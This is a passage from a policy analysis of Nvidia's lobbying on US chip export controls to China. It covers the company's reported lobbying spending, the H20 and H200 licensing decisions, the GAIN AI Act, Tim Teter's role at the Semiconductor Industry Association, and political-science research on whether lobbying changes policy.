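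Nvidia's lost revenue gives a very rough idea of what China missed. If Chinese customers had spent the missing $27 billion on H200s at $25,000 each, they would have bought about 1.1 million. David Feith's middle estimate for smuggling implies that China had about 2 million H100 equivalents in total at the end of 2025, so the extra chips would have increased its computing power by roughly half. At the pace at which leading developers have been scaling up, that is worth

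log₂(1.5) × 6 months ≈ 3.5 months

of progress. The estimate covers only one year of lost sales, part of which was Beijing's doing. It is too high if Nvidia could not have made the extra chips, or if distillation lets Chinese developers manage without them. It would be higher if it also counted the chips that Chinese companies could not buy between 2022 and 2025. But the industry and the hawks cannot both dismiss the other side's number, because they are arguing about the same chips. If Nvidia lost very little, China was denied very little, and if the controls cost Nvidia tens of billions of dollars, they also kept a great deal of computing power out of China.

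## How much did the lobbying change policy?

Nvidia's reported federal lobbying spending rose almost eightfold in 2025. That year the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, promised H20 licences, opposed the GAIN AI Act and allowed H200 sales. But Trump had also replaced Biden in January and brought in advisers who wanted to sell more American chips abroad. Lobbying probably made the most difference to the H200 decision and the least to the end of the Diffusion Rule.

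### What the companies reported spending

| Organisation | Period | Reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | December 2022 to end of 2023 | about $0.6 million |
| Nvidia | 2024 | $0.64 million |
| Nvidia | 2025 | $4.97 million |
| Nvidia | First half of 2026 | $2.54 million |
| SIA | 2025 | $1.8 million |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $2.99 million |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $3.53 million |

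The Nvidia figures up to 2024 and the OpenAI figure come from Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics. For Nvidia in 2025, Issue One gives $4.95 million, while *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) gives $4.97 million. Quiver Quantitative, which tracks disclosures, recorded the last quarter of 2025 at both $1.44 million and $1.46 million, so Nvidia probably amended a filing. The 2026 figures combine first-quarter totals from the Revolving Door Project and Fortune (2026) with second-quarter totals from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

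Nvidia built most of its Washington operation in 2025. In the first quarter of 2024 it paid two outside firms $80,000 each, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. Over four quarters, that rate adds up to $640,000, which equals its total reported spending for 2024. By the third quarter of 2025 it had five in-house lobbyists and spent $1.9 million, according to the tracking site Legis1. Two of the five had lobbied for Intel and another for the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA).

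These are small sums for Nvidia. $4.97 million is about 12 minutes of sales at the revenue it reported for fiscal 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.62 million on lobbying in 2025. AMD also raised its lobbying budget that year, while Intel and Qualcomm cut theirs substantially, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

Nvidia did not always outspend supporters of tighter controls. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying and Nvidia spent $1.25 million. On chip exports, some of the money is therefore on the side of regulation, although POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But Anthropic's total is no better than Nvidia's as a measure of spending on export controls, because Anthropic also lobbies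 on other AI laws and had a public dispute with the White House in early 2026. Think tanks do much of their work through research papers and testimony to Congress, which do not count as lobbying contacts.

### Banks's $5 million

At the December 2026 Senate hearing, Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose the GAIN AI Act. That amount matches what Nvidia reported for the whole of 2025 on every issue. Banks submitted the act on September 2, so Nvidia's filings for the second half of the year give a generous upper limit:

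$1.90 million + $1.46 million = $3.36 million

Some of this money paid for other work. Nvidia's filing for the last quarter also listed the Chip Security Act, quantum computing, energy, competition policy and workforce development. The filings would not include advertising, so the full campaign against the act might have cost more, but they do not support the $5 million figure.

Banks's claim about the lobbyists was better supported. Nvidia had 34 lobbyists, up from 4 in 2022, according to *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026). Legis1 counted only five on Nvidia's own staff, so most of the 34 presumably worked for outside firms.

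### Tim Teter and the SIA

CBS News reported on December 1, 2026, that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Teter had long served on the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association and helped direct its lobbying.

The SIA itself spent far less than $10.5 million. Turner puts its 2025 lobbying at $1.8 million, the most in its history, including $250,000 for outside firms. Adding Nvidia's spending that year gives

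$4.97 million + $1.8 million ≈ $6.8 million

which leaves about $3.7 million that Pritchard could not trace in the filings. Nvidia's spending in 2026 would explain much of the gap if CBS included it. CBS might also have added the fees that outside firms report, which would count some money twice. In either case, the total covers lobbying on other subjects as well as China.

According to Turner, one former SIA official said Teter had co-opted the group to fight stricter controls, and another called him an "aggressive attack dog" who came to dominate it. Both spoke anonymously. The SIA had opposed unilateral controls since at least 2020, when Nvidia had little presence in Washington, so Teter did not need to change the group's basic position.

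Teter might have changed which issues the SIA fought over and how hard it fought. If Representative Bill Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia is right, the SIA objected to chip tracking on technical grounds that Nvidia, its most powerful member, did not share. But nobody has shown that Teter wrote or requested the SIA's statement.

In its policy on public engagement, Nvidia says that having a seat on a trade association's board does not mean it agrees with the association's position on any particular issue. That rule is reasonable for a company that belongs to several associations, but it doesn't address the former officials' complaint that Nvidia had too much say in the SIA's position.

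### Contacts and gifts outside the spending totals

Three people familiar with Teter's communications told CBS that he spoke to senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. Legis1 does not list Teter among Nvidia's five in-house lobbyists in the third quarter of 2025. The omission may be legal if lobbying took up less than a fifth of his time, but it makes Nvidia's lobbying filings a poor guide to who spoke for the company.

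Jensen Huang sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government. Lobbying filings don't have to include his work on the council or his private meetings with Trump.

Nvidia's quarterly lobbying totals also exclude gifts. The company pledged $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, about five times what it spent on lobbying in 2025, according to a New York Times report retold in *What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings* (Barber, 2026). The same report said Trump took Jensen Huang to Beijing after US officials had twice briefed Trump about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. Barber asks whether the pledge and Jensen Huang's access changed how officials judged the risks. Senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and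 Means committees began investigating the administration's dealings with Nvidia on November 12, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

Investment pledges are harder to classify. Arizona's Democratic senators, Mark Kelly and Ruben Gallego, welcomed Nvidia's commitment to make AI supercomputers in the United States. Nvidia may have wanted to build there anyway, to reduce its dependence on Asian factories or avoid tariffs, and a company can get political credit for an investment it had already planned. Neither the company's $500 billion announcement in April 2025 nor Huang's dinner at Mar-a-Lago that month prevented the H20 restriction.

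Paid commentary is less well documented: the publication Transformer could not link Nvidia to the influencers whom Brian Mast accused of taking money.

### What political science can add

Political scientists have had trouble showing that lobbying money buys results. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington. The side with more resources had only a small advantage, and most policies did not change during the study. One reason is that well-funded groups often oppose each other. Nvidia, for example, opposed the GAIN AI Act, while Microsoft and Amazon supported it.

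Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued instead, in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), that lobbyists mostly help politicians who already agree with them, by supplying research, arguments and labour. On this account, a lobbyist can affect policy without changing anyone's mind. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, already wanted American chips to dominate foreign markets, so Nvidia did not have to persuade him. It could still help him win arguments inside the government by supplying sales figures and technical claims about Huawei.

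In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman report an experiment in which an advocacy group asked congressional offices for meetings and told a randomly chosen set of them that the attendees were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the attendees were donors. This is good evidence that donations can get someone a meeting, but the experiment did not test whether the officials then changed a policy.

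Huang's meetings with Trump are well documented, but showing that they influenced policy would require evidence that Trump decided differently because of them. Issue One reports that Nvidia has spent $6.19 million on lobbying since December 2022 and has had "several major policy wins". The presidency also changed hands in that period, so the timing cannot separate the effect of lobbying from the effect of a new president.

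Some companies also matter too much to the economy for officials to ignore, whether they lobby or not. *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang* (Spiering, 2026) argues that the president's relationship with Huang increasingly supports his economic vision. *Trump hands the tech bros control over policy* (Porter, 2026) suggests that Trump supported Huang's return because officials consider Nvidia indispensable to American AI, or because Trump owns Nvidia shares. Neither motive would depend on Nvidia's lobbying.

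### Comparing the main decisions

| Decision | What chip firms wanted | Result for them | Main explanation besides industry lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 chip rule | A pause | Lost | Biden officials wanted to close gaps in the 2022 rule |
| H20 restriction, April 2025 | No new limits | Lost | Concern about Chinese supercomputers |
| End of the Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Withdrawal | Won | Gulf deals and complaints from allies |
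| H20 reversal, July 2025 | Licences | Won | Trade talks over magnets |
| GAIN AI Act, December 2025 | Removal from the defence bill | Won | White House plans to sell more chips |
| H200 decision, December 2025 | Permission to sell | Won | Trump's wish for revenue, and advisers who favoured sales |
| Three bills, December 2026 | Removal or softer terms | Losing, with some softer terms | Broad support in Congress, then the Nvidia scandal |

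These seven decisions are too few and too different to measure the effect of lobbying statistically. They also leave out individual licences and quiet changes to regulations, where companies may get more of what they want. But they do show that Nvidia does not always get its way when its chief executive can reach the president. Huang had already met Trump when the government restricted the H20 in April 2025.

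The Diffusion Rule would probably not have survived even without Nvidia's opposition, because it had many other opponents, from Oracle to European governments, and the Gulf deals were about to be announced. Nvidia may have affected the timing or the accompanying warning about Huawei's chips, although officials had their own reasons for issuing the warning.

The H20 allows a closer comparison because the government made opposite decisions about the same chip within about three months. Trump was president both times, and Huang had access to him before each decision. Between the two decisions, China's limits on rare earths and magnets became central to the trade talks. That change fits the explanation that the trade talks led to the reversal, but officials' accounts conflicted, and Huang also had more time to make his case.

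### The H200 decision

The case for Nvidia's influence is stronger for the H200. Evans (2026) reports in *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* that Teter testified that Huang drove Nvidia's push to sell the chip in China. The trade explanation is also weaker here, because Chinese officials obstructed most purchases, which would be odd if they had sought the concession.

Teter's testimony shows who led the effort at Nvidia, but not what persuaded Trump. The president also saw a chance to raise money. Teter said the stated rationale on the H200 was that more money should go to the Treasury, according to Bardella (2026) in *THE AGENDA*. Sacks and Lutnick had also been defending chip sales to China since the summer.

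BIS also set its performance limit high enough to allow AMD's chip, which is another reason for caution. If officials had wanted only to reward Huang, they could have set the limit lower and still allowed the H200. They also kept Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China. Most plausibly, Huang strengthened a case that several officials already supported, and Trump gave him part of what he wanted.

### The two defence bills

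Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, so Nvidia would have had an advantage against the GAIN AI Act even without a large campaign. The White House's own opposition probably decided the outcome. If Nvidia supplied arguments to officials who already opposed the bill, as Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests, it could have made them more effective without causing their opposition.

A year later Nvidia had the same advantage and lost it. Its reported lobbying spending had not fallen, averaging $1.27 million a quarter in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.24 million in 2025. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together then spent 22 percent more in the third quarter than in the second, according to POGO, but that total does not show how much of the increase came from Nvidia.

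The scandal over Huang and Megaspeed probably helped remove the last obstacles to the three bills, but the bills had already made much of their progress by then.

The industry got softer terms on Blackwell sales, chip tracking and tool servicing, which resemble what companies wanted. Company lobbying may not fully explain these terms, because the Dutch government also lobbied for weaker tool controls, and sponsors often soften a bill to win votes without any particular company asking.

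### Where a request can be traced to a rule

The best-documented influence came through written comments on the October 2022 rule. In its 2023 response, BIS described companies' requests, explained its decisions and made several of the technical changes they had asked for.

The H200 conditions could provide similar evidence. If Congress published the proposal that Teter assembled from Chinese buyers' edits alongside the conditions BIS finally imposed, readers could see which of the buyers' changes officials had accepted. A list of meetings or Nvidia's $4.97 million in lobbying spending would not show this.
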